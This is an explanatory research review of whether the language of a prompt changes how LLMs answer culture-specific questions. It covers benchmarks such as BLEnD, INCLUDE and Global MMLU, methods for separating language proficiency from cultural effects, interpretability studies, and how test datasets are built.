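# Does culture change how the language of a prompt affects AI answers? Testing it, and the shortage of data to test it with

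## The question and how a test can answer it

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, usually with far more English than any other language. Users give it a prompt, which can be a bare question or an instruction with some material to work on and a note on the form the answer should take. Most well-known models accept prompts in many languages, but the quality of their answers varies by language, and sometimes the content does too. Researchers have argued for several years over whether these differences change when the question depends on local culture.

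The choice of prompt language is a practical one for users. Someone who speaks Hindi and English can type in either, and a company with a chatbot for Indonesian customers can pass each message to the model unchanged or translate it into English and translate the answer back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, took up to 100 real requests in each of ten languages from a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-4o judge which ones needed local cultural knowledge. The share ranged from 30% to 74% across languages. These figures are rough because the samples were small and a model did the judging, but even 30% is a substantial share of everyday use. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that even generic requests for advice, which don't mention a country, drew culturally different answers in different languages.

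### One question in four versions

Children start preschool at different ages in different countries, so the starting age makes a convenient test question. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, use it to show how a single question yields four:

| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| About the United States | At what age do kids start preschool in the US? | 美国的孩子几岁开始上幼儿园？ |
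| About China | At what age do kids start preschool in China? | 中国的孩子几岁开始上幼儿园？ |

Each row changes only the language and keeps the right answer the same, while each column changes the society and keeps the language the same. The Chinese question about China is a native-language prompt, meaning a question in the main language of the place it concerns. Its English counterpart, usually a translation, is the English prompt. In the American row, English is the native language, and the Chinese version represents a Chinese speaker asking about life abroad. Ying and colleagues built an experiment on sets of questions like this one.

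All four versions are culture-specific, because answering them well requires knowing something about one society's institutions. A culture-agnostic question, such as an arithmetic problem, has the same answer everywhere. Many tasks fall in between. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) classifies mathematical reasoning as insensitive to context and hate speech detection as sensitive to it, because norms about what counts as hateful differ between societies.

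Researchers collect such questions into a benchmark, a fixed set with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. For *BLEnD*, one of the best known, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 question templates on topics such as food, family, school and work. They put these to people from 16 countries or regions, in 13 languages. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one that the local respondents gave.

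The languages in these benchmarks differ widely in resource level, meaning how much digital text and labelled data exist in them, and there is no agreed scale for it. Liu and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which makes Arabic low-resource. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) sorts its languages into four levels and puts Arabic in the top one, with French, Japanese and Chinese. The term "low-resource languages" can therefore cover different languages in different papers.

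### Country and language as substitutes for culture

The survey by Pawar and colleagues uses an anthropologist's account of culture, which places it within people (beliefs, traditions), between them (how they deal with one another) and in the objects they make. No benchmark measures all of that. In practice, researchers pick a country, ask about life there, and treat its main language as the language of that culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) chose its 20 countries partly because each one's main language is relatively exclusive to it. That makes it safer to treat language as a stand-in for culture, but it tends to exclude languages shared between countries, for which this assumption is least safe.

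People speak Spanish in some twenty countries, but Ying and colleagues let Spain represent all of them, and acknowledge that using one country per language is a limitation. The choice of country matters more for some languages than for others. On the questions that Myung and colleagues asked in the local language, GPT-4's scores for Spain and Mexico differed by 4.35 percentage points, while its scores for South and North Korea differed by 31.63 points.

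Even among countries that share a language, a model can do better in that language on questions about one country and better in English on questions about another. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the same benchmark to 33 language-society pairs. On questions about Egypt, GPT-4.1 scored 64.6% in Arabic and 58.2% in English. On questions about Morocco, it scored 31.2% in Arabic and 43.4% in English. If a study had included only one of these countries, its conclusion about whether to use Arabic or English would have depended on which one.

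Culture also varies within a country. When Myung and colleagues asked five people from the same place the same question, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes on average. A national score can easily miss regional and minority cultures.

Writing in a language also doesn't guarantee an answer that fits the society where people speak it. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home, and tried two ways of getting it to answer as someone from Japan. When they asked in English and added "You live in Japan", the reply described nerves and anxiety. When they asked in Japanese without that sentence, the reply described a fun and exciting way to deepen a friendship, which an annotator marked as culturally inappropriate. The Japanese verb is closer to "face off against", so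 the translation may partly explain the difference.

### Why one comparison is not enough

Suppose a model scores lower in Hindi than in English on questions about Indian weddings. It may retrieve facts about India more readily through English, or its Hindi may be weak on every subject, so that it would lose just as many points in Hindi on long division. In the second case, the gap would not be evidence about culture. The wedding scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the disagreement in this field to confusing the two. Proficiency, meaning how well a model handles a language whatever the subject, usually favours English. Knowledge access, meaning how readily the model retrieves a fact it has learned when asked in a given language, may favour the local language. A raw score combines the two effects, which can cancel out.

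The remedy is to put culture-agnostic questions to the same model in the same two languages, and to subtract twice:

- **Language gap** = score with native-language prompts − score with English prompts, on the same questions.
- **Culture effect** = language gap on culture-specific questions − language gap on culture-agnostic questions.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented scores | Native-language prompt | English prompt | Language gap |
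|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific questions | 58% | 60% | −2 |
| Culture-agnostic questions | 62% | 74% | −12 |
| **Culture effect** | | | **+10** |

The two rows together show a culture effect of ten points. On questions that have nothing to do with culture, this model scores 12 points lower in the local language than in English. If the drop had been the same on the cultural questions, the native score there would have been 48%, but it was 58%. The top row alone shows a near tie, with English slightly ahead, and could lead a reader to conclude that culture makes no difference.

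English can still be the better choice when the culture effect is positive. The user in this example gets slightly better answers about local life in English than in the local language, 60% against 58%. The language gap is the relevant number for choosing a language today. The culture effect helps explain that gap and suggests what might happen if the model got better at the local language.

The subtraction also assumes that weak proficiency lowers scores by the same number of points on both sets of questions. This may be wrong, because a long word problem can require more grammatical skill than a short question about snacks, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect with a statistical model instead of subtracting raw percentages.

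Translation can also distort the result. The study's cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English, while its culture-agnostic questions came from a benchmark translated from English. Translation errors will therefore lower the English score on the cultural questions and the native-language score on the culture-agnostic ones, and both inflate the culture effect. Native speakers screened the English versions of the cultural questions, which should limit the errors in that set.

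### How "prompt in English" became the default

The advice to prompt in English dates from models much weaker than today's. In *GeoMLAMA*, Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested the guess that a country's own language is the best way to get at knowledge about it. Annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya chose 16 everyday topics that exist everywhere but differ between countries, such as staple foods and the colour of a wedding dress. The team turned these into 3,125 fill-in-the-blank sentences, split equally among English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. Eleven multilingual models ranked a list of candidate words for each blank. To stop a model from choosing a word merely because it is common, the team subtracted from each word's score the score it received when the sentence named no country.

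Iran was the only country whose own language worked best. English worked best for China and India, and Persian worked best for the United States. For Kenya, Chinese and Persian tied for best.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias, meaning that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Chinese writers, for example, have little reason to mention that rice is a staple food in China. Their evidence is thin. The words for "rice", "staple food" and "China" occur together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and 3 times in the Chinese one, but that difference mostly reflects the size of the two editions. The English edition has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rate per sentence is nearly the same in both.

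All eleven models did best on American questions when the prompt was in Persian, although Persian was one of the weaker languages overall. A quirk of the Persian sentences or the scoring seems a more likely explanation than American knowledge stored in Persian. Most scores were between 30% and 40%, and Hindi was the only language used to represent India.

Separate studies, using tasks with little cultural content, found that models did better in English. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, *MEGA* (2023) reported 58.3% with English templates and 54.4% with native-language ones, though the native templates were unedited output from Bing's translator. Liu and colleagues averaged ChatGPT's scores on six benchmarks, with the model reasoning step by step. For the languages they class as low-resource, the average rose from 41.8 in the original language to 59.0 when Google Translate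 first translated the question into English. For high-resource languages it rose less, from 53.8 to 61.4. They also point out that such benchmarks are often themselves translated from English, which removes most of what is local.

Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for Arabic with newer models in *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*. They tested GPT-4o, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, and Jais-13B, a model built for Arabic, on 11 datasets of Arabic tweets, news and other text, with tasks such as spotting spam, propaganda or hate speech. The instructions and answer labels were both in Arabic, both in English, or mixed (Arabic instructions with English labels). They ran each arrangement with and without three worked examples, for 198 experiments in all.

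English instructions did best on average, followed by the mixture and then Arabic. Without worked examples, GPT-4o's mean score across the 11 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 with English instructions and 0.64 with Arabic ones. Llama scored 0.50 with English and 0.45 with Arabic, and Jais scored 0.48 and 0.38.

The Arabic model gained most from English, which is less surprising given that English makes up much of its training data and its developers translated most of its instruction examples from English. It also failed in ways that have little to do with understanding Arabic text, such as declining to answer or labelling the worked examples instead of the new tweet. More important for the question of culture, the tweets and articles stayed in Arabic throughout, and only the wording around them changed. The study therefore compares languages of instruction, and its "non-native" prompt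 differs from an English prompt as defined above.

Later results conflict. *CulturALL* (2026) cites the 2022 finding in favour of English but reports the reverse. English prompts scored 36.40% on its culturally grounded tasks, 8.08 points below the native-language originals. In the scores that Ousidhoum and colleagues published, GPT-4.1 did better on questions about France in French (78.6%) than in English (67.4%), but far worse on questions about Ireland in Irish (41%) than in English (60%). In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), where models had to operate software functions on a user's behalf, Arabic requests beat English ones in only 10 of the comparisons. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) found that Slovak prompts modestly improved analysis of Slovak media, but the gains were statistically significant only for identifying locations. *No One Fits All* (2026) trains a system to choose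 a prompting strategy instead of using a fixed rule. Each of these comparisons measures the language gap for a particular mix of task, language and model, so one can favour English and another the local language without either being wrong.

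## Why the same question gets different answers in different languages

A language gap can have at least six causes, and several can act on the same answer. The model may be weak in the language of the prompt. It may have learned a fact from text in another language and fail to retrieve it in the prompt's language. When a question names no country, the language may act as a country cue, a hint about which society the user means. Translation may have changed what the question asks. Safety training, in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, may rely mostly on English examples and work differently in other languages. A model that searches the web also gets different pages for a Hindi query than for an English one.

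Each route predicts its own pattern, and for each there is a comparison that holds the others roughly still:

| Route | Prediction | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proficiency | Lower scores in the weaker language on every subject | Culture-agnostic questions in both languages |
| Facts tied to the language of learning | Local facts come out best in the local language, and facts from English text in English | Questions that name the country, in both languages, set against culture-agnostic ones |
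| Country cue | Answers change with the language mainly when the question names no country | The same question with and without the country, in each language |
| Translation loss | The translated version does worse, whichever language it is in | A machine translation against one that a bilingual speaker has corrected |
| Safety training | Refusals differ between languages on sensitive topics but not on harmless ones | The same model before and after safety training, in both languages |
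| Web search | The difference appears or grows when search is on | The same prompts with search on and off |

### Weak skill and hard-to-reach facts

The evidence for weak proficiency is the most consistent. Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability on culture-agnostic questions in English and 13 other languages, and no model did better in any of the other languages than in English. Ability was 0.79 lower on average in those languages, measured on the study's own ability scale rather than in percentage points. Even in Chinese and French, it was lower by 0.44 and 0.37.

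A model can be poor at a language and still know a lot about the country where people speak it. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), models often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on questions about Germany or Spain, although the same models did badly in Chinese and Hindi.

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and Shaham (2025) illustrate the retrieval problem with a traveller in eastern Java who asks a chatbot about the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from the time of King Kertanagara. If the inscription appeared only in Indonesian training text, the model may fail to answer a question about it in another language, even one it handles well. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models that translated well still had trouble using knowledge across languages, both in general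 knowledge tests and in a Harry Potter quiz.

The most direct test is to change the text a model is trained on. *BertaQA* (2024) has the same questions in Basque and English, some about Basque culture and some about the wider world. Most models did worse in Basque on both kinds. After further training on Basque text, a version of Llama 2 did better in Basque on the local questions and better in English on the global ones. Its English score on local questions also rose, so some but not all of what it learned from the Basque text carried over to English. Better Basque alone would not produce this split, because it should help with both kinds of question.

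Other benchmarks show a similar split, though without controlling what the models were trained on. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), translating into English first usually helped on general questions, while models usually did better in the original language on questions specific to that language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that Llama-3-70B got 2.36% of facts wrong in the language associated with them and 9.85% in other languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025) also found that models did better in the native language on local questions, except in Hindi. It cautions that without the training data, nobody can tell whether a small gap means that a model transfers knowledge well or that its English text happened to cover the topic.

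Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues found that models often failed in Indian languages on factual questions they answered correctly in English, and that the gap shrank when the prompt mixed the Indian language with English (*Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, 2026).

The native-language advantage also depends on the model. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), all four frontier models did better on region-specific questions in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Of the 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 18 did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. The models missed some regional facts in both languages, and these facts were concentrated in particular countries. Changing the prompt's language is unlikely to help with them, because the models probably lack that knowledge.

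*NaijaFacts* (2026) shows how missing knowledge can look like an effect of culture. Average accuracy on questions about Nigeria was about 20% in English and 11.2% in Yorùbá, the lowest of any language and country pairing. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on questions about the United States and Britain. Subtracting the Nigerian drop from the other two gives Yorùbá an apparent culture effect of 13 to 15 points, but nothing suggests that the models recalled more facts about Nigeria in Yorùbá. Accuracy on Nigeria fell less because it was already so low in English that it had little room to fall.

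### Language-specific knowledge

*Language Specific Knowledge* (Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) uses its title as a term for knowledge that a model "appears to access more readily or represent more accurately" in one language, which the paper calls the expert language. In the opening example, Llama-3.1-8B is asked which sport American women tend to watch most. It gave the right answer, tennis, in only two of the languages tested, Hindi and Japanese.

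A systematic search for expert languages used three sets of English multiple-choice questions: *BLEnD*, a set of claims about national customs called CultureAtlas, and a set on everyday social reasoning. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions into 15 other languages, and nine small and mid-sized models answered them in all 16. The procedure grouped training questions by topic, found the language with the highest accuracy for each group, and used that language for new questions on the same topic. On CultureAtlas, this beat the best alternative by a relative 10.4%.

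The expert language was often not the local one. For a group of questions about Chinese customs, the procedure chose Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model. In the other two sets, it chose English for most groups. If models could recall facts about a country mainly when prompted in its own language, the procedure should have chosen Chinese more consistently for the Chinese group. Several languages sometimes tied for first place, so some of the choices were probably due to chance.

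Gemma-3-12b's English score on *BLEnD* also looks suspicious. It got 24% on the four-option questions in English, about what guessing would give, and 51% when it chose the language itself. The instructions or the required answer format may have caused the low score, since a model of that size should do better than chance on questions about everyday life. The definition of language-specific knowledge doesn't exclude such cases, because it depends on which language works best, whatever the reason.

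### English as an internal pivot

Researchers have also looked for causes inside the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can read a hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to it early to see which word comes out.

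In 2024 Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English, translate a word between two languages other than English. The model's intermediate states often decoded to the English word, according to *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026). Other work that year proposed that models convert a prompt into English, reason in English and convert the result back.

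Later work narrowed the claim. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites models trained mostly on Japanese that default to Japanese instead, and research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found concepts not tied to any particular language. *LinguaMap* (2026) is closer to the view that English is the default. Its own measurements suggest that early layers map the prompt into a shared space of meanings, middle layers do the task, and late layers produce the output language. *LinguaMap* reports that retraining only the last layers, 3–5% of the parameters, made two models answer in the right language over 98% of the time with no loss of accuracy.

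Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the instruments themselves, on up to 12 models and 27 languages. They read the same hidden states in three ways:

- the logit lens
- a "tuned" lens, which first learns to correct for differences between intermediate and final layers
- a statistical map of where each language's hidden states usually lie

In the later layers, the logit lens showed more English than the other two methods. The tuned lens may err the other way and show too little English, because its training pulls it towards the language of the final output. The results also varied by model. In translation between two non-English languages, English competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

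Whether a model is found to "think in English" therefore depends on the model and on the method used to study it. Even firm evidence that a model works through English would leave the cultural question open, because the model could process a question about Chinese weddings in English and still retrieve the Chinese facts.

### Neurons active only in the local language

Ying and colleagues looked for a link between internal activity and cultural content. They had found that models often answer questions about a society better in its own language than in English, and they wanted to know why. They examined Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese. The units they measured, called neurons, sit in the part of each layer where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge. The analysis for Chinese went as follows:

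1. Ask the same question about the United States in English and in Chinese, and record how strongly every neuron activates at each token of the answer.
2. In each layer, pool these values and keep the neurons responsible for the five highest. These are the question's key neurons. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a question has at most 160 of them, out of more than 450,000 neurons.
3. Calculate the share of the Chinese version's key neurons that are not key neurons in the English version.
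4. Average this share over all the American questions, then repeat the procedure with questions about China.
5. Compare the two averages.

The formula for the third step is:

**Share active only in Chinese** = |N(Chinese) − N(English)| ÷ |N(Chinese)|

N is the set of key neurons in each version, the minus sign removes the neurons that both sets share, and the vertical bars mean the number of neurons left. As an invented example, if the Chinese version had 150 key neurons and 60 of them also appeared in the English version, the share would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%.

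Both averages compare Chinese with English, so neurons that only handle Chinese grammar should count about equally in each. A higher share for questions about China would suggest that Chinese prompts activate additional neurons when the question is also about China.

The results mostly followed that pattern. In Llama-3-8B, the share was higher for local content in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, the languages in which the model also did better on local questions than in English. In Sundanese it did no better than in English, and the share was lower. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was higher for local content in Chinese and Korean, where the model also did better than in English, and lower in Persian and Sundanese, where it did not. Spanish did not fit the pattern, which the team attributes to its similarity to English.

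Ying and colleagues suggest that these neurons let the model access knowledge that it doesn't fully use when prompted in English. But the evidence is a correlation, which could have other explanations. For example, the neurons may be responding to differences in wording between answers about China and answers about America.

The team disabled neurons only to decide how many to keep per layer. Disabling the key neurons sharply lowered Llama-3-8B's score on American questions in English but barely affected its score on a separate set of science questions. To test the explanation, they would have to disable the neurons found only with Chinese prompts and see whether the advantage of asking about China in Chinese disappeared.

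In the Korean test, the Korean instruction told the model it was a Korean person explaining the country's culture to a foreigner, while the English instruction gave it no such role. That role suits questions about Korea better than questions about America, so it could have changed the activity even without the change in language.

### When only the language hints at the country

All the questions in the neuron analysis name the country, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the language, but people often leave the country out. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. The model had the local fact but didn't give it when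 the only cue to the country was the language of the prompt.

The questions used to measure this had two options, one American and one from another country. One question asked whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". Each question appeared in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Seven models answered the questions with the options in both orders.

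The team compared English prompts that stated the country with local-language prompts that did not. The English prompts usually scored more than 10 points higher. The gap reached 68 points for Aya-8b in Bengali and was smaller in larger models, at 35 points for Gemma2-9b and 22 for Gemma2-27b. Because the prompts also differed in language, weakness in Bengali may account for part of the 68-point gap.

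A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, sharply narrowed the difference in every model and language. But in a creative writing test, where models wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, stating the country made the stories more alike, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical.

The team then looked for the layers responsible in Gemma2-9b. They copied the hidden state at the last token of a Russian prompt into the model while it processed the English version. The Russian prompt labelled its options with letters, and the English one used numbers. A state copied from an early layer had little effect, while one from a very late layer made the model give the Russian prompt's answer, including its letter. At around layers 23 to 30, the model became more likely to choose the Russian option but kept the English prompt's numbering, so the copied state had carried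 information about the country rather than a finished answer. Stating the country had a stronger effect in the same layers.

Finally, they tried steering, which means changing the model's internal activity directly. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that stated the country, subtracted the average from prompts that did not, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it answered other prompts. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Gemma2-9b chose the local option:

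| Country | Language only | Steered with other countries' average | Steered with its own | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the language alone was a weak cue. English was not a strong cue for the United States either. The model chose the American option 59.9% of the time when the prompt named no country, and 89.5% of the time when the prompt stated that the user lived there. Language shifts answers in the expected direction, but this model did not reliably treat a Russian prompt as being about Russia or an English one as being about the United States.

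Steering improved the local scores without changing the prompt, though less than stating the country did. A difference calculated from questions about names also worked on questions about cities, and one calculated from English prompts worked in other languages. The team saw a similar improvement with options from several countries, which suggests that steering did more than make the model avoid the American option in each original question. Steered stories were also less stereotypical than those written with the country stated.

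Steering is stronger evidence than the neuron comparison because it is an intervention. It shows that the model could produce many local answers that the language of the prompt had not elicited. The test covered only five languages and no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Translation, safety training and web search

Studies differ in which language version may contain translation errors. Agarwal and colleagues translated from English, so any errors are in the other 15 languages. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) translated questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture into English, so any errors are in the English version.

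Safety training can hide an answer that a model would otherwise give. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they read the probabilities it had given to the possible answers. On sensitive topics, these probabilities matched the surveys slightly better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The two figures come from different prompts, so the refused ones may have been easier to match. Better evidence is that weakening the internal signal for refusal led the model to give answers it had already encoded.

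Models refused less in the local language when the prompt told them to imagine being a local person, but the direction of the change depended on how the prompt framed the question. If English safety training merely failed to carry over to other languages, refusals should have fallen under every framing. The study did not vary the language of the safety training, so it can't show how much the training language matters.

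Guo and colleagues searched Google for their questions in both the local language and English, and had GPT-4o rate the content of the top ten pages. Local-language searches found better material on cultural entities, opinions, and proverbs or slang, while English searches did better on social norms and everyday common sense, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start.

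Native speakers could answer 96% of the Chinese questions on norms and all of those on commonsense without looking anything up, but only half of those on entities. This supports the reporting-bias explanation better than the Wikipedia word counts do. However, the ratings are for the pages, and a chatbot given a poor page may still answer correctly from its training.

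## Choosing the test questions

A dataset suited to measuring the culture effect would have:

- culture-specific questions that local people wrote in their own language
- an English version of each one that asks the same thing
- culture-agnostic questions in the same two languages
- similar difficulty and the same answer format in both sets
- enough questions in each language to tell a real difference from chance

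Even an accurate translation can make a question ambiguous. A question on a Greek driving test doesn't need to mention Greece, because everyone who takes the test knows which country's rules apply. In English, the same question could be about Britain or Australia, and a model that can give the correct rule for Greece may still be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues put the country's name at the start of every cultural question, in both languages, and the instructions in *INCLUDE-2.0* name the country that each question comes from.

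If the questions are so easy that a model answers nearly all of them correctly in both languages, or so hard that it does little better than guessing in both, the gap between its scores will be close to zero however much its skill in the two languages differs. The answer format can also change the gap, because a model only has to read the language to answer a multiple-choice question but also has to write in it to answer an open one. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), the set of questions on specifically Swedish facts was also the only set without answer options, so the paper could not fully separate the effect of local content from that of the format.

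The number of questions needed depends on how often a model gets a question right in only one of the two languages. On the region-specific questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*, this happened with 16% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. If the figure is 25%, the 95% margin of error on a language gap is roughly:

**Margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √n**

Here n is the number of questions. With 100 questions the margin is 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. The margin for the culture effect is larger, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), because it combines the errors from both sets. With 100 questions in each set, it is 14 points, too wide to distinguish the ten-point effect in the earlier invented example from zero.

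### One template for every country

To write the questions for *BLEnD*, Myung and colleagues asked at least two people from each country for 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, and told them to avoid stereotypes. They then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country. One question they kept was "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with the name of each country, and native speakers translated the questions into the local languages.

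Five local people then answered each question, giving up to three short answers each. Outside North Korea, where few annotators were available, all of them had lived in the country or region for more than half their lives. One or two reviewers per country removed answers that misread the question, grouped different wordings of the same answer, and translated everything into English.

This makes countries easy to compare. Iran and Greece get the same questions, so a difference between a model's scores for them can't come from different questions. But the method also leaves out many questions that only local people would think to ask, such as one about a particular festival or television programme. Although the answers are local, the local-language questions are translated from a general template. Zhang and colleagues argue that templates may not reflect how local knowledge naturally appears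 in a language.

Some templates fit certain countries poorly. On average, a question drew about one "I don't know" for every five valid answers, with country averages ranging from 0.42 in South Korea to 1.91 in Northern Nigeria. These replies were more common for questions about sports and holidays. The method also does not ensure that answers differ between countries. Answers overlapped most between Indonesia and its province West Java, followed by the United States and Britain, and Spain and Mexico. A model could get many of the West Java questions right by giving the usual Indonesian answer.

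*BLEnD* also has 37,557 multiple-choice questions, with wrong options taken from other countries' answers. The questions exist only in English, so they can't be used to measure a language gap.

The larger problem for measuring the culture effect is that *BLEnD* has no culture-agnostic questions. Ying and colleagues partly filled this gap by having GPT-4o translate the American questions into six other languages. Their version has 9,500 questions, 500 for each combination of language and country. Comparing its Chinese-language questions about China with those about the United States keeps the topic and format the same, which few other datasets allow.

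American questions are still culture-specific, though, so using them as the control can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a model is equally good at Chinese and English, but Chinese gives it a five-point advantage on questions about China and English gives it a five-point advantage on questions about America. The Chinese score minus the English score is +5 for China and −5 for America, and subtracting the second gap from the first gives ten points, twice the advantage that Chinese gives on questions about China.

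### Translated exams with cultural labels

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an English benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides it in 42 languages, including English, and labels some questions by whether they depend on culture.

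They gave 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, to 200 professional and community annotators. The labelling worked as follows:

1. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a region or an English dialect.
2. If half or more of them chose the same tag, the question received it.
3. A question with at least one tag counted as culturally sensitive, and all others counted as culturally agnostic.
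4. The team copied each label to the same question in the other 41 languages.

By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. They included all the sampled questions from a subject called Moral Scenarios, whose instructions refer to "moral standards in the US".

Most of the sensitive questions were about the West. Of those tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Of those tagged with a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the questions about Western culture.

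Translating a question about American law into Hindi doesn't change its subject. The sensitive questions can be used to test how well a model handles American subjects in Hindi, but they are almost useless for testing whether Hindi helps with questions about India. The 2,058 agnostic questions are more useful here, because they can serve as the control for cultural questions from another source.

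The two sets also differ in subject. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set, while science, technology and mathematics make up 45% of the agnostic one. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, and Singh and colleagues attribute this to models generally doing better in the humanities and social sciences. In Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind in 15 languages, models scored lower on the sensitive questions. Which kind is harder therefore depends on which questions are selected.

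The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive ones. The agnostic questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, and the sensitive ones 5.7. In high-resource languages, the figures were 3.3 and 6.8.

Part of this contrast was inevitable because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the two rankings share most of their data. The sensitive set is smaller, so its ranking is noisier, and its different mix of subjects could change the order even if culture played no role. A fairer test would compare the sensitive set with random sets of the same size (792 questions) and with agnostic questions from the same subjects.

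Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MuBench*, tried to remove cultural content instead of labelling it. They had GPT-4o translate twelve English benchmarks, including MMLU, to produce a collection in 61 languages. GPT-4o then flagged translations in which the cultural context had shifted, since this can change the right answer. When it flagged a question in one language, the team removed it from all of them.

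GPT-4o flagged only 18,058 of the 873,946 MMLU samples, about 2%. The team also removed poorly translated questions, which brought the total loss to about 12% of MMLU. Singh and colleagues' annotators had labelled 28% of their sample as culturally sensitive, but they included questions that require cultural knowledge even if the answer doesn't change with the language. For example, a model needs American knowledge to answer a question about the US Supreme Court, but the right answer is the same in Thai as in English. Many such questions probably remain in MuBench, so it would be risky to treat the whole collection as culture-agnostic.

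### Exams from the country itself

Questions from local exams avoid the problems of translating from English. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. They came from school and university exams, professional certifications, and licence tests such as driving tests. Native speakers compared the extracted text with the original documents, corrected errors, and removed questions that relied on images or tables.

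About 60% of the questions Romanou and colleagues used in INCLUDE were new, and the rest came from existing collections, including CMMLU for Chinese and ArabicMMLU for Arabic. A result that appears in both ArabicMMLU and the Arabic part of INCLUDE may therefore rest on the same questions. Similar collections exist for Korean (KMMLU), Indian languages (MILU) and Greek (GreekMMLU). All of these collections take questions from local exams and other local sources.

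A question written locally may have little to do with local culture. A Korean chemistry exam, for example, mostly tests chemistry. According to Thellmann and colleagues, 14.3% of the questions in a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams are culturally sensitive, compared with 95.4% in a set from Danish citizenship and residence tests.

Exams also cover what schools and authorities think people should know. INCLUDE-2.0, the later and larger version, has 17,067 questions on biology and 14,065 on mathematics, but only 982 on performing arts and 921 on visual arts. Its regional questions cover topics like speed limits, voting ages and national history, while those in *BLEnD* cover snacks and family life. For disputed historical events, the exam's official answer counts as correct, and *INCLUDE-2.0* warns that this penalises minority views.

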